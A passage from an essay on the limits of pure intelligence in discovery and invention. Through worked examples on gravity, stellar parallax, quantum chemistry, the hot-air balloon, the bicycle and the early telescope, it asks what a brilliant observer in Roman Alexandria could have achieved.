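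Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. Several theories fit the same data, so we cannot tell from the data which is true. The table illustrates it with four laws of attraction towards the Earth's centre, all set to agree at ground level.

| How the pull depends on distance r from the Earth's centre | Drop in strength from the ground to 2 metres up | Strength at the Moon's distance, relative to the ground |
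|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 1 |
| 1/r | 0.3 parts per million | 1/60 |
| 1/r² | 0.6 parts per million | 1/3,600 |
| 1/r³ | 0.9 parts per million | 1/216,000 |

A webcam cannot detect differences of less than a millionth, however intelligent the mind studying its footage. A longer film of the same apple would hardly help, because the laws differ noticeably only at distances the apple never reaches. General relativity is even harder to pick out, because its corrections to Newton's theory near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion.

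titotal's argument defeats the strong reading, but not Yudkowsky's actual wording. A mind can list general relativity as a possibility without any evidence that favours it. A computer program that found physical laws in data might seem to support him further, but a commenter under *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a forum post, objected that its makers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a situation where that was bound to be useful. Another commenter, who appears to be Yudkowsky himself, agreed that the program did not support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

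A list of possible laws is still useful to someone who can make other observations. Anyone who had worked out the table above would know to study the Moon instead of falling apples.

### From the apple to the Moon

The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away and orbits the Earth every 27.3 days. An object moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T², which for the Moon is 0.0027 metres per second squared. A falling apple accelerates at 9.8, about 3,600 times as much. Since 3,600 is 60 squared, the comparison favours the third row of the table.

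The native could have obtained every number in this calculation. Eratosthenes had estimated the size of the Earth from the lengths of shadows, and Greek astronomers had put the Moon at very roughly 60 to 70 Earth radii. The acceleration of falling objects can be found from a pendulum without a good clock. A pendulum a metre long makes about 43,000 full swings a day, and assistants can count them while using the stars to time the day. The Moon's distance would have needed more care because the comparison uses its cube, so an estimate 10 percent too high would change the result by a third. But the Moon's apparent position shifts by nearly a degree with the observer's location on Earth, and the unaided eye can measure that shift reasonably well.

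The native would also have needed the formula for circular motion and the idea that the Moon is falling. Historians disagree about how hard that idea was to reach. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, notes that leading researchers on the origins of the *Principia* did not believe Newton could have thought of universal gravity as early as 1666, but sets out a route to the law that he considers feasible with Galileo's knowledge and skill. *How a falling apple could have helped Newton discover universal gravity* (2024) looks for the missing step in a thought experiment from one of Newton's manuscripts. Newton imagines throwing a stone from a high mountain, faster and faster, until it circles the Earth without landing. Anyone in Alexandria could have imagined that too, though Galileo started with a better account of falling bodies than anyone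 in the Roman world had.

General relativity would have stayed out of reach. In *Incandescence* (2008), a novel by the science fiction writer Greg Egan, a civilisation without steam engines, electric light or astronomy discovers the theory, but Egan explains in a passage quoted by The Technium that the premise works only in the right place. His aliens live inside a rock orbiting close to a large black hole, where they cannot see the sky but can watch how loose objects drift. Egan points out that even on a space station around the Earth, someone who pumped out the air and left paper clips floating at rest would eventually see some of them move back and forth in time with the station's orbit. This motion would reveal the Earth's gravity even without a window.

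Close to a black hole, the same kind of patient watching can distinguish Einstein from Newton. Consider an object whose orbit is slightly out of round, so that it moves a little inwards and outwards as it goes. According to Newton, one in-and-out cycle takes exactly as long as one orbit. According to Einstein, it takes longer by a factor of

1/√(1 − 6GM/rc²),

where M is the mass of a central body that does not spin, r is the distance from it and c is the speed of light. At a distance of 12GM/c², the cycle takes 41 percent longer than the orbit, and anyone who can count would notice. For Mercury, which is the planet most affected, the difference is less than one part in ten million. It turns Mercury's orbit by about 43 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Astronomers needed telescopes and long records to find it, and they first had to subtract the pull of the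 other planets, which is more than ten times as large.

Egan adds that his aliens live in curved and twisted tunnels, which makes curved geometry easier for them to accept. The Alexandrian might not need that help. But Alexandria is too far from a black hole for the effects to be large enough to see, however intelligent the observer.

### One star and one planet

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BCE that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year as the Earth changes position, an effect called annual parallax. Nobody saw this shift with the naked eye, and in the sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe still cited its absence as evidence against a moving Earth. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement in 1838, for the faint star 61 Cygni, whose parallax is about 0.3 arcseconds.

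The human eye can separate two points about 60 arcseconds apart, so a single sighting is 200 times too coarse. An observer can improve on that by averaging. If each sighting has an independent random error of 60 arcseconds, the error in the average of N sightings is 60/√N. Setting this equal to 0.3 gives

N = (60/0.3)² = 40,000.

That only makes the error as large as the parallax. Reducing it to a third of the parallax would take nine times as many sightings, or 360,000. Over forty years, that is about 25 a night, which a team of observers could manage. They might need fewer, because people can line up two marks more precisely than they can tell two points apart. So random error alone would not have stopped a determined native.

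Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because they push every sighting the same way and taking more sightings does not average them out. The atmosphere bends starlight, so a star halfway up the sky looks about 60 arcseconds higher than it is. Cold air bends light more than warm air. If winter nights in Alexandria were 12 degrees Celsius colder than summer nights, the star would seem to move by about 2.4 arcseconds between the seasons. This false shift is eight times the parallax and, like parallax, repeats every year.

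An observer could avoid most of the bending by watching the star when it was directly overhead, and 61 Cygni passed almost directly over Alexandria around 100 CE. That would leave only a few minutes for sightings each clear night. The instrument would also have to stay still. At the rim of an instrument with a radius of two metres, 0.3 arcseconds is 3 thousandths of a millimetre, and wood and bronze would warp by more than that between winter and summer. Bessel avoided many such problems by measuring 61 Cygni against two faint stars close to it, which the same errors affect almost equally, but neither of those stars is visible without a telescope.

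The Earth's motion, combined with the finite speed of light, causes another yearly shift, of about 20 arcseconds. James Bradley found it while looking for parallax and explained it in the 1720s. By the same arithmetic, around 80 sightings would reduce the random error to a third of this shift, and the instrument would need to hold steady only to about a fifth of a millimetre. So a very good observer in Alexandria might just have found evidence that the Earth moves, but would not have detected the parallax.

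Finding the shape of Mars's orbit required much less precision. Tycho spent some twenty years recording the positions of the planets with large quadrants and other sighting instruments that had no lenses, and his best measurements were accurate to one or two arcminutes (an arcminute is 60 arcseconds). When Kepler tried to fit a circular orbit to Tycho's positions for Mars, he was left with a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes, 1,600 times the parallax of 61 Cygni. He trusted Tycho's measurements enough to give up the circle, and he eventually arrived at the ellipse.

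This was probably within the native's reach. Tycho's instruments needed careful metalwork and a generous patron, and Alexandria could have supplied both. The native would have had to measure more accurately than local astronomers did. Ptolemy, who worked in the city a few decades after 100 CE, accepted errors of about 10 arcminutes, which would have hidden the discrepancy. Mars is most useful for this purpose when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, which happens only once every 26 months. Kepler had ten such occasions from Tycho's records, and observing that many would have taken the native about twenty years. Kepler's analysis took roughly five more years, but a much better mind might have finished it in weeks.

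### When the equations are known

Planets are unusually easy to reason about because one simple force governs nearly all of their motion. An instrument builder also has to know how glass, steel and other materials behave. *Think Twice* suggests that once experiments have confirmed a model of a process, a sufficiently powerful mind can run the model millions of times faster than the real process and learn from that instead. Suppose somebody gave the native the complete equations of quantum mechanics, which describes atoms and electrons. Could the native work out a recipe for clear glass without lighting a furnace?

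The physicist Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were much too complicated to solve. Electrons repel one another, so nobody can work out exactly what each one does on its own. The equation covers all of them together, and its solution assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the group. Suppose the native allows each electron just ten positions in each of the three directions of space. One electron then has 10³ possible positions, two have 10⁶ arrangements between them, and n have 10³ⁿ. A single unit of silica, the main ingredient of glass, has one silicon atom and two oxygen atoms, with 30 electrons in all. Those electrons have 10⁹⁰ possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

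At one step of arithmetic per second, ten hours a day, the native would complete about 500 million steps in forty years. A mind a million times as fast would complete about 5 × 10¹⁴, a negligible fraction of 10⁹⁰.

Modern physicists avoid this by approximating. The most widely used method, density functional theory, works with the density of the electrons, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. It predicts many properties of ordinary crystals well. But physicists need computers to use it in all but the simplest cases, and they learned which approximations to trust by comparing the results with measurements. For some materials the usual approximations fail badly. Experimenters discovered superconductivity in copper oxides in 1986, and theorists still do not agree on how it works, even though they already knew the basic equations then.

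A much better mind might well find better approximations. Nobody has shown that the materials people care about are as hard to calculate as the worst cases, and physicists have found shortcuts before. So the limit is less firm than the figure of 10⁹⁰ makes it look, although any shortcut would have to be extraordinarily good to be usable without a computer.

Even a perfect shortcut would need a description of the material, which the equations do not supply. Roman glass often had a blue-green tint because the sand contained a little iron. Its bubbles and streaks depended on how hot the furnace was and how long the glass stayed molten. The hardness of steel depends on a small percentage of carbon and on how fast the smith cools it. To predict how a batch of glass would turn out, the native would have to know how much iron was in the sand, and the easiest way to find out in Alexandria would have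 been to melt some and look at the colour.

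## Telling a missing idea from missing means

Aristotle had the tools for experiments he never thought of doing. Some inventions were likewise idea-limited, meaning that the materials and tools were available and only the idea was missing. An invention is means-limited if nobody could have built it with the materials, tools and labour of the time, even with the idea. The lone native could start building an idea-limited device immediately, but would have to improve the means before building a means-limited one.

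A rough way to tell a missing idea from missing means is to measure the lag between the arrival of the last prerequisite and the invention itself. The shorter the lag, the less likely it is that a better mind could have helped, because it would have had to wait for the same prerequisite. The aeroplane had a short lag. The economist Alex Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) that it needed an engine with a lot of power for its weight, which nobody had until about 1880. He puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

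In an earlier Marginal Revolution post, *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), Tabarrok used the title phrase for ideas that people could have had much sooner than they did. The blog Isegoria calls them "time-traveler technologies", because a time traveller could introduce them without first developing dozens of other technologies.

Technologies and their prerequisites form a branching network, which Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* maps with more than 1,550 entries. If the prerequisites of a device became available at dates t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the device became possible at the latest of them, and for an invention made at date D the lag is

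L = D − max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

But short lags can add up. If a device is at the end of a chain of forty inventions, and each came fifteen years later than it could have, the lags total 600 years. A short lag shows only that a genius born just before the invention could not have sped it up much. A genius born in ancient Alexandria, near the start of the chain, could have begun saving time much earlier, and their pupils could have continued.

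The test also depends on what counts as the invention. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, insists in The Roots of Progress' *Epistemic standards* that a device has to be practical. Hero's steam-driven sphere falls far short of this standard. According to an analysis Crawford cites, James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force. His standard is sometimes too strict for the Alexandrian question, since one working telescope would count even if nobody could afford a second. But he is right that anyone claiming that an invention came later than it could have must check every part, material and manufacturing process, because any of them could have been the obstacle.

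### Four inventions that look late

In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers, from a family of French paper-makers, sent up a large cloth bag lined with paper and filled with hot air. That November, two men flew over Paris in one of their balloons. A cubic metre of air weighs about 0.26 kilograms less at 100 degrees Celsius than at 20, so a round balloon 15 metres across would lift some 450 kilograms. Its surface would take about 700 square metres of linen, weighing perhaps 180 kilograms, which leaves about 270 kilograms for a basket, a fire and two passengers.

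The linen is the most likely hidden prerequisite for the balloon. At ten threads per centimetre in each direction, a square metre of cloth contains two kilometres of thread. If a spinner with a hand spindle makes 50 metres an hour, the thread for the whole balloon would take about 28,000 hours, about a year's work for ten spinners. Spinning wheels had made cloth much cheaper by the Montgolfiers' time. But Egypt was famous for its linen, and large merchant ships already carried hundreds of square metres of sail. A rich patron in Alexandria could have paid for a balloon, though a private experimenter could not. Glue or sheets of papyrus might have sealed the cloth well enough for a short flight.

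The Montgolfier brothers flew their balloon without the right theory, believing that their fire gave off a special light gas. Chemists had recently identified hydrogen, which is much lighter than air, and this may have encouraged them to try. Alexandrian scholars had a better starting point in Archimedes' account of why things float. The balloon is probably the strongest case of an invention that people in 100 CE had the means to make but had not thought of.

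The flying shuttle looks even simpler. A weaver passes a shuttle back and forth to carry the crosswise thread between the lengthwise threads. In 1733 John Kay put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle and attached a string and handle that jerked it across quickly. The historian Anton Howes, in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, stresses that Kay added only wood and string, needed no special skill or science, and worked on wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. The law was against Kay because his device saved labour. Competitors copied it, and angry weavers eventually drove him to France. Howes quotes a later inventor who said that millions of weavers had used the ordinary shuttle for more than five thousand years without speeding it up.

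Five thousand years overstates the lag, though. Kay's device suits a horizontal loom with foot pedals that separate the threads, leaving the weaver's hands free. Such looms spread in Europe only from about the eleventh century, and Roman weavers mostly worked at upright ones. Any European weaver might still have thought of the device in the some 700 years before Kay did. It would also have saved less labour in Alexandria. On the figures used for the balloon, a square metre of cloth takes 40 hours to spin. If it takes another four to weave, halving the weaving time reduces the total by less than 5 percent, so a clever Alexandrian would have done better to work on spinning.

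Smallpox inoculation requires little more than a needle. Someone takes matter from a patient's sores and puts it into a scratch on a healthy person, who usually gets a milder illness and is then immune. During the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 2 percent of inoculated people died, compared with about 14 percent of those who caught smallpox naturally. People in China, India, the Ottoman Empire and parts of Africa practised inoculation before western Europeans did. Western Europeans already had the means but lacked the idea until they learned it from people who practised it.

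For the native, the doubtful prerequisite is smallpox itself. Some Egyptian mummies have scars that look like smallpox, but the oldest securely identified viral DNA dates from around 600 CE. If the disease had not reached Alexandria by 100 CE, nobody there could have invented inoculation or had any reason to want it. If it had, the hard part would have been to show that deliberately infecting healthy people was worth the risk, which takes careful counting but no equipment. Tabarrok gives the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, as an example of a late idea, and he thinks Aristotle or one of his students could have recommended it.

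The bicycle is harder to classify because its history contains several inventions. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a German baron, built a two-wheeled wooden machine with iron tyres. It had no pedals, so the rider pushed off the ground. Even so, Drais reached 12 miles an hour on it, according to Crawford (2019). Pedals came by the 1860s, the high-wheeled penny-farthing around 1870, the chain-driven "safety bicycle" in 1885 and inflatable tyres in 1888.

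Crawford rejects bad roads and horses, two popular explanations for the delay. People can ride on dirt, and cyclists later campaigned for better roads. A bicycle was cheaper to buy and keep than a horse, and inventors had been designing human-powered vehicles since the 1400s. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way* gives more weight to roads, and adds that Drais's machine was too heavy and clumsy.

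Bearings are a better candidate. Crawford at first thought that Drais had used only ancient technologies, until the computer scientist Nick Szabo told him that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings. Crawford's running list of late inventions, The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long*, mentions only "brass bearings". The difference matters because a Roman metalworker could have cast a plain brass sleeve for an axle to turn in, but could hardly have made small, hard balls of equal size. If plain sleeves were enough, Alexandrians could probably have built Drais's machine, and its lag is enormous. The safety bicycle needed light wheels with wire spokes and cheap, accurate chains, so its lag is a few years or decades.

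### Why simple things look late

Once people know an answer, they tend to overestimate how easily they would have found it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Inventors spent centuries on four-wheeled carriages that a passenger or servant had to power. Drais's machine was not obvious to them, though it seems obvious to anyone who has seen a bicycle. One inventor got from Paris to Versailles in his carriage, but these vehicles were presumably too heavy to be useful. Crawford thinks the crucial step was to give up on a mechanical carriage and build something more like a mechanical horse.

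The way people choose examples for lists of late inventions makes the bias worse. They pick devices that look simple now, often because someone has already removed everything unnecessary, and they leave out ideas that seemed just as simple but failed. Someone choosing among all these ideas in 1700 would not have known which ones would work.

Some inventions that seem late turn out not to be. Crawford (2022) was puzzled that navies did not send messages by flag until the late 1700s, although flags are ancient and the military need was obvious. Howes then pointed out that sailors need telescopes to make out the details of distant flags, so the delay counts only from the invention of the telescope. The writer Brian Potter, with help from the AI model Claude, systematically checked whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Tabarrok reports that most could not. Among the exceptions,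 the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came quite late.

Even these could not all have been invented in Alexandria. Chemists had known of ether for about 300 years before surgeons used it in the 1840s, but Roman craftsmen had neither the strong acid nor the distilled alcohol needed to make it. A stethoscope can be a wooden tube, but to learn anything from it a doctor has to know which sounds go with which diseases, and the surest way to find out is to open the bodies of patients who have died.

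People who look for hidden prerequisites can also go too far, because they can nearly always find another one. By 2022, Crawford said he could not immediately think of a gap that his model left unexplained, and even the bicycle no longer surprised him. In his model, once an invention is technically possible and has a market, people still need time to get the idea, free themselves from other work, raise money and experiment. He considers delays of several decades normal for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and delays of centuries before that.

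This may be a good explanation of history, but it also supports most of the case for intelligence. For many of those "normal" centuries, nobody was trying, or people were trying the wrong design, and a better mind could have saved much of that time. Howes, in a passage Crawford quotes, says that when people don't innovate, "it is often simply because it never occurs to them to do so". That would improve the native's chances if a better mind is more likely to have such thoughts. But Howes believes that people catch the habit of improving things from others, in which case a brilliant Alexandrian might not have it either.

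A few late ideas required no new materials or tools. Philosophers long treated knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one such case, someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right at that moment. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) suggests that these cases appeared about 2,300 years late, because they seem to rely on nothing that people learned in between. An Indian philosopher, Dharmottara, had described similar cases in the eighth century.

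### When several people invent the same thing

Inventions often come in clusters, with several people independently making the same one at about the same time. If a missing idea were usually the obstacle, one would expect inventions to come at scattered times, whenever the right person turned up. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. Their list includes calculus, the telephone, the disputed claims to the telescope, and stellar parallax. Bessel, Friedrich Struve and Thomas Henderson all published measurements of stellar parallax within about two years, using precise instruments that earlier astronomers did not have.

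Such coincidences would be rare if the yearly chance of making an invention had stayed low. Suppose an invention has been possible for 1,000 years, with a one in 1,000 chance each year that somebody makes it. After the first inventor succeeds, the chance that a second succeeds independently within a year is still only one in 1,000. If second inventors repeatedly appear that quickly, the yearly chance must have risen sharply not long before. The arrival of a missing prerequisite would explain the rise.

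A new need would also explain it. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. The miner's safety lamp shows why attention matters. Several people designed one around 1815, after terrible explosions in English coal mines. The best-known design was an oil lamp surrounded by wire gauze, and people had been able to make lamps and wire for centuries. The timing depended mostly on demand, and someone who had thought about the problem earlier could have solved it earlier.

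Merton went further in a 1961 paper. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that only those made once need special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings unpublished, and others later rediscovered them. Individual genius could still explain discoveries that several people made, though *Classics in Historiography of Science* infers that it cannot. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but they were two of the ablest mathematicians in Europe. If only one person in a million can make a discovery, a population with several such people can still make it twice.

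Talent also matters more where fewer people are working. Suppose 200 people are working on a problem, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of solving it in a given year. The average wait for a solution is about five and a half years. If a far more capable person joins them, with a one in two chance each year, the wait falls to about 1.7 years. With only two ordinary people working on the problem, the average wait is 500 years, and the same newcomer reduces it to two. Clusters of inventors mostly come from crowded modern fields, so they can't show that an exceptional person would have made little difference where hardly anyone was trying.

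How common such clusters are is also in dispute. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that a list of examples proves only that independent discovery can happen, and that estimating how often it does requires counting discoveries made only once as well. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. A study of structural biologists, who register nearly every protein structure they work out, found that 2.9 percent of proteins involved independent discovery. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of American patents.

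Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years. At 10 percent a year, that falls to 12 percent. He finds that important work attracts more competitors, at least when people can recognize its importance in advance. He concludes that the main course of science and technology is fairly secure, but that many of its offshoots depend on particular people.

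*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 historically important inventions from between 1800 and 1970 and finds a much higher rate than Clancy does. More than one person or team had made some kind of effort in 105 cases, and in 72 there were several successes or near-successes. The rate is higher partly because the paper looks only at famous inventions. The count of 105 also includes mere descriptions, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that nobody could yet have built. It is also hard to establish that inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock developed a process for hardening rubber, apparently only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

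During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had similar prerequisites but little contact, and over several decades they developed different specialities. After travel became easier, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians had always had pencils, paper and excellent training. Prerequisites seem to determine how early an idea can arise much more firmly than when somebody actually has it.

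### Giving an ordinary person the knowledge

A more direct way to separate the two is to imagine a time traveller who brings the idea but not the means. In an essay on her blog world spirit sock puppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace considers a bicycle expert who goes back to the year 1200. She guesses that the expert could demonstrate the idea in wood, iron and leather, but doubts that the result would be worth paying for, since the expert would have no machines to make bicycle parts and might not know how those machines work. A microwave oven would be hopeless, because it depends on too many layers of other technology.

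She then imagines sending back everyone alive in 2020 without their equipment. Between them they know how to use the tools of 2020 to make more of the same, but they may not know how to get there from the tools of 1200, because each generation passes on its current methods and forgets many of the old ones. On this view, much of what a culture accumulates is in its objects rather than in anyone's head. The traveller would thus know what to aim for but not how to start, while a native who has spent time in the workshops would know what Roman tools can do but not what to aim for.

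Commenters under the essay disagree about how serious this is. One describes how Martín López, a shipbuilder with Hernán Cortés, directed people from Tlaxcala who had never built such ships as they built a fleet for the attack on the Aztec capital. But the most important components came from the Spaniards' own ships, so López still benefited from the tools and workshops of Spain. Another commenter thinks Grace's picture fits technology best, science less well and mathematics least, because mathematical knowledge hardly depends on tools. A traveller to Alexandria, for example, could teach place-value numerals on the first day.

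Kelly, on The Technium, describes the BBC television series *Rough Science*, in which scientists on an island made devices including a telephone, a phonograph and a radio from materials they found there. He says that in some cases their tools and materials were no better than a wealthy Greek could have obtained in 300 BC. In other cases they may have had better ones, and good steel tools or a coil of copper wire would save months of work. The designer Thomas Thwaites found even a toaster very hard to make from raw materials. The scientists also knew the physics and knew that each device was possible. Their success is some evidence that knowledge can make up for poor tools, but we learn little from it about how anyone would have got that knowledge.

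Two well-known stories take opposite sides. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a foreman from an arms factory wakes up in sixth-century England and builds factories and telephone lines within a few years. In Poul Anderson's "The Man Who Came Early" (1956), an American soldier with some engineering training is thrown back to Iceland around the year 1000. He can't use the smith's tools properly, his proposals don't suit the place, and he dies in a feud. The stories aren't evidence of what would happen, because each author decided how much the hero could do with the local tools. But Anderson's hero has to work with his hands, and he lacks the manual skill that many time-travel stories take for granted.

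Kelly adds that knowing something can work is "worth at least 100 IQ points". The number can't be literal, since a hundred points is more than six standard deviations on the usual scale, far beyond anything a test can measure. But such knowledge can save a lot of time. Suppose a workshop has twenty promising projects, each of which takes three years to try, and only one can succeed. If it tries them in random order, it will take more than thirty years on average to finish the right one, compared with three years if it knows which one works.

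This advantage helps much less when the means are missing. People always knew that heavier-than-air flight was possible, because they could see birds. That inspired many designs for wings, but no one flew an aeroplane until there were light engines. This history counts against a commenter's claim, under Grace's essay, that anyone who knows a thing is possible is already 90 percent of the way to making it.

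The native would not have the traveller's certainty, but could sometimes get close to it by reasoning and a cheap trial. Archimedes' principle implies that a bag of lighter air should rise, and the native could test this in an afternoon by holding a small bag of thin cloth over a brazier. Other projects could not be checked so early. Craftsmen in Roman Egypt tried for centuries to turn cheaper metals into gold, and even a very intelligent person could not have worked out from what was known in 100 CE that they were wasting their time.

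## The telescope

A telescope can be as simple as two lenses in a tube, so of the three instruments, the lone native had the best chance of building this one. That chance depends mostly on whether anyone could have made one of the two lenses well enough with Roman tools.

### How two lenses magnify

Light from a distant point arrives as parallel rays. A convex lens, which is thicker in the middle than at the edge, bends them so that they meet behind it, at a distance called the focal length. The front lens of a telescope, or objective, forms a small upside-down image there. The observer looks at this image through a second lens, the eyepiece, which acts as a magnifying glass.

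If an object spans a small angle θ (in radians, each about 57 degrees), an objective with focal length f₁ forms an image θf₁ high. Through an eyepiece with focal length f₂, that image spans an angle of θf₁/f₂. The magnification is therefore

M = f₁/f₂.

An objective with a focal length of 1,000 mm and an eyepiece with a focal length of 50 mm magnify 1,000/50 = 20 times. If the eyepiece is convex, the lenses stand 1,050 mm apart and the view is upside down. The earliest telescopes had a concave eyepiece, thinner in the middle, placed in front of the point where the rays would meet. A 50 mm concave eyepiece gives the same magnification, but the view is upright and the lenses are only 950 mm apart. *History of Telescopes and Binoculars* (Greivenkamp and Steed, 2017) describes a very similar telescope that Galileo built in 1609–10. It magnifies 21 times, with a 980 mm objective and a total length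 of 927 mm, and shows a patch of sky only half as wide as the Moon.

A magnification of eight times is enough to show Jupiter's four largest moons. They are almost bright enough to see with the naked eye, but the planet's glare hides them until a telescope separates them from it. The same magnification shows Venus as a crescent, because the planet is up to an arcminute across when it is nearest Earth. Galileo found Jupiter's moons in January 1610, when his telescopes magnified about 20 times. According to *The invention of the telescope*, he had confirmed by the end of that year that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which proved that it circles the Sun.

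A telescope needs only clear glass or rock crystal, an objective lens with a long focal length, an eyepiece lens with a short one, and a reason to put the two together. Making the objective's surface accurate enough is the difficult part.

### Covering most of the lens

A lens gives a sharp image only if the rays through every part of it meet in the same place. If part of the surface is tilted wrongly by some angle, it bends the light off course by about half that angle, and the eyepiece magnifies the error. Someone who can see details of 60 arcseconds will notice errors of 20 arcseconds in a telescope that magnifies three times. So the tilt can be wrong by up to about 40 arcseconds, which is a height error of a thousandth of a millimetre across a patch 5 mm wide.

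Spectacles work with much worse surfaces than a telescope's objective lens does. As Telescope Engineering's *The First Telescope* explains, the pupil is only two or three millimetres wide in daylight, so the wearer looks through a small patch of the lens at a time. An objective uses its whole surface at once, so the image blurs if different patches focus light at different points.

Using just one small patch of the objective would not help, because of diffraction. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, and the smallest angle that an opening of width D can resolve is about

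θ = 1.22λ/D,

where λ is the wavelength, about 0.00055 mm for green light. A pupil of 2.5 mm gives 55 arcseconds, close to the actual limit of the eye. An opening of 10 mm gives 14 arcseconds, and one of 15 mm gives 9. Better polishing cannot get round this limit, and a stronger eyepiece only enlarges the blur. If the good part of an objective is no wider than the pupil, the telescope makes things look bigger but adds no detail. The maker needs a good area about a centimetre wide.

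The optical engineer Rolf Willach tested 57 spectacle lenses from the early sixteenth to the mid-seventeenth century to find out how often they had such an area. His results appear in *The origins of the telescope* (2010) by van Helden, Dupré and colleagues. He used each lens as an objective with a modern eyepiece and photographed an optician's chart six metres away. Five lenses were fairly good, four were mediocre and 48 were extremely bad. One of the best, from before 1530, magnified the chart 3.3 times, but the bottom two lines were still illegible, as they were to the naked eye. When Willach covered all but the central 10 mm of the lens with a cardboard ring, the whole chart became sharp. The same ring barely improved the mediocre lenses.

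Willach concludes that the telescope became possible when somebody covered the outer part of the objective lens with a ring, known as an aperture stop. His candidate is Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker from Middelburg, who asked the Dutch government for a patent on 2 October 1608. Willach found no sign that lenses had improved just before then. He also argues that rivals could not have copied a secret grinding technique within weeks, but anyone who saw the device could copy a ring. In *Long Route to the Invention of the Telescope*, Willach and van Helden stress that nobody had a telescope in the summer of 1608 and everyone had one a year later.

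The rival claims also fit this account. Within two weeks of Lipperhey's application, Jacob Metius of Alkmaar said that he had made a similar instrument two years earlier, and the government gave him 100 guilders to improve it. Sacharias Janssen of Middelburg was another claimant, and his son later said that his father had copied an Italian's device in 1604. *The invention of the telescope* adds that an Italian poet, Raffaello Gualterotti, had put a similar device aside as "a feeble thing". Several people may well have put two lenses in a tube and seen a blurred image before one of them covered the rim. The government refused Lipperhey a patent because his instrument was too easy to copy. A newsletter from that year, cited in *The promise of recent and future observatories and instruments* (2013), names him as the inventor.

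Zik and Hon (2013) raise two objections in *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope*. They say that almost any pair of convex and concave spectacle lenses, even poor ones, can magnify up to three times. Willach's photographs suggest that poor lenses are not good enough if a telescope has to show more than the naked eye does, but the first buyers may not have required that. Zik and Hon also say that only Galileo's telescopes had aperture stops until the end of 1610. Their evidence is a letter from that December in which Christopher Clavius, a leading Jesuit mathematician in Rome, asked Galileo why he used such large lenses and then covered most of them. Clavius is unlikely to have asked this if every telescope in Europe had a covered lens.

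However, the Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta sketched a spyglass in August 1609 with an opening of about 1 cm in a tube more than 6 cm wide. The original instruments could settle the matter, but none by Lipperhey or his rivals survive, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. Willach's thesis is plausible but unproven. It also requires lenses with a good centre, because the ring could not rescue any others. Such lenses had existed for about 80 years by 1608.

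Nobody knows how Lipperhey would have thought of the ring. *The First Telescope*, written by a professional telescope maker, points out that a half-polished lens has a clear centre and a frosted rim, so it acts as its own aperture stop. The paper's guess is that Lipperhey looked through such a lens while checking it for scratches.

### Lenses before Lipperhey

People had been shaping clear stone into lenses for thousands of years. The oldest known lenses are in the eyes of Egyptian statues, and *The fascinating early history of optics! Archaeological optics 2009* dates the earliest of these to about 2575 BCE. The most famous ancient lens is a piece of rock crystal from the eighth century BCE, found in an Assyrian palace at Nimrud in modern Iraq. The Assyriologist Giovanni Pettinato suggested that it came from a telescope. A British Museum curator quoted by IFLScience thinks it was more likely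 furniture inlay, partly because it lay beneath fragments of decorative blue glass, though it could have served as a crude magnifier.

*Think Twice* cites the Nimrud lens to show that people had lenses 2,700 years ago, and asks why they took so long to make telescopes. But this lens is oval and roughly ground, with a focal length of only about 12 cm. A telescope made with it would need an eyepiece with a focal length of 2.4 cm to magnify even five times, and the view would be badly blurred. Ancient lenses are also difficult to tell from jewellery, as Gresham College points out, so many finds would not prove that anyone used them to see with.

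The Visby lenses, rock crystals from the Swedish island of Gotland that date from the eleventh or twelfth century, are better evidence of skill. Schmidt, Wilms and Lingelbach, in *The visby lenses*, measured ten of them and found that the two largest focused light about as well as the specially shaped lenses in modern projectors. They concluded that medieval people understood optical design much better than historians had assumed, but a craftsman could have arrived at the shape by trial and error.

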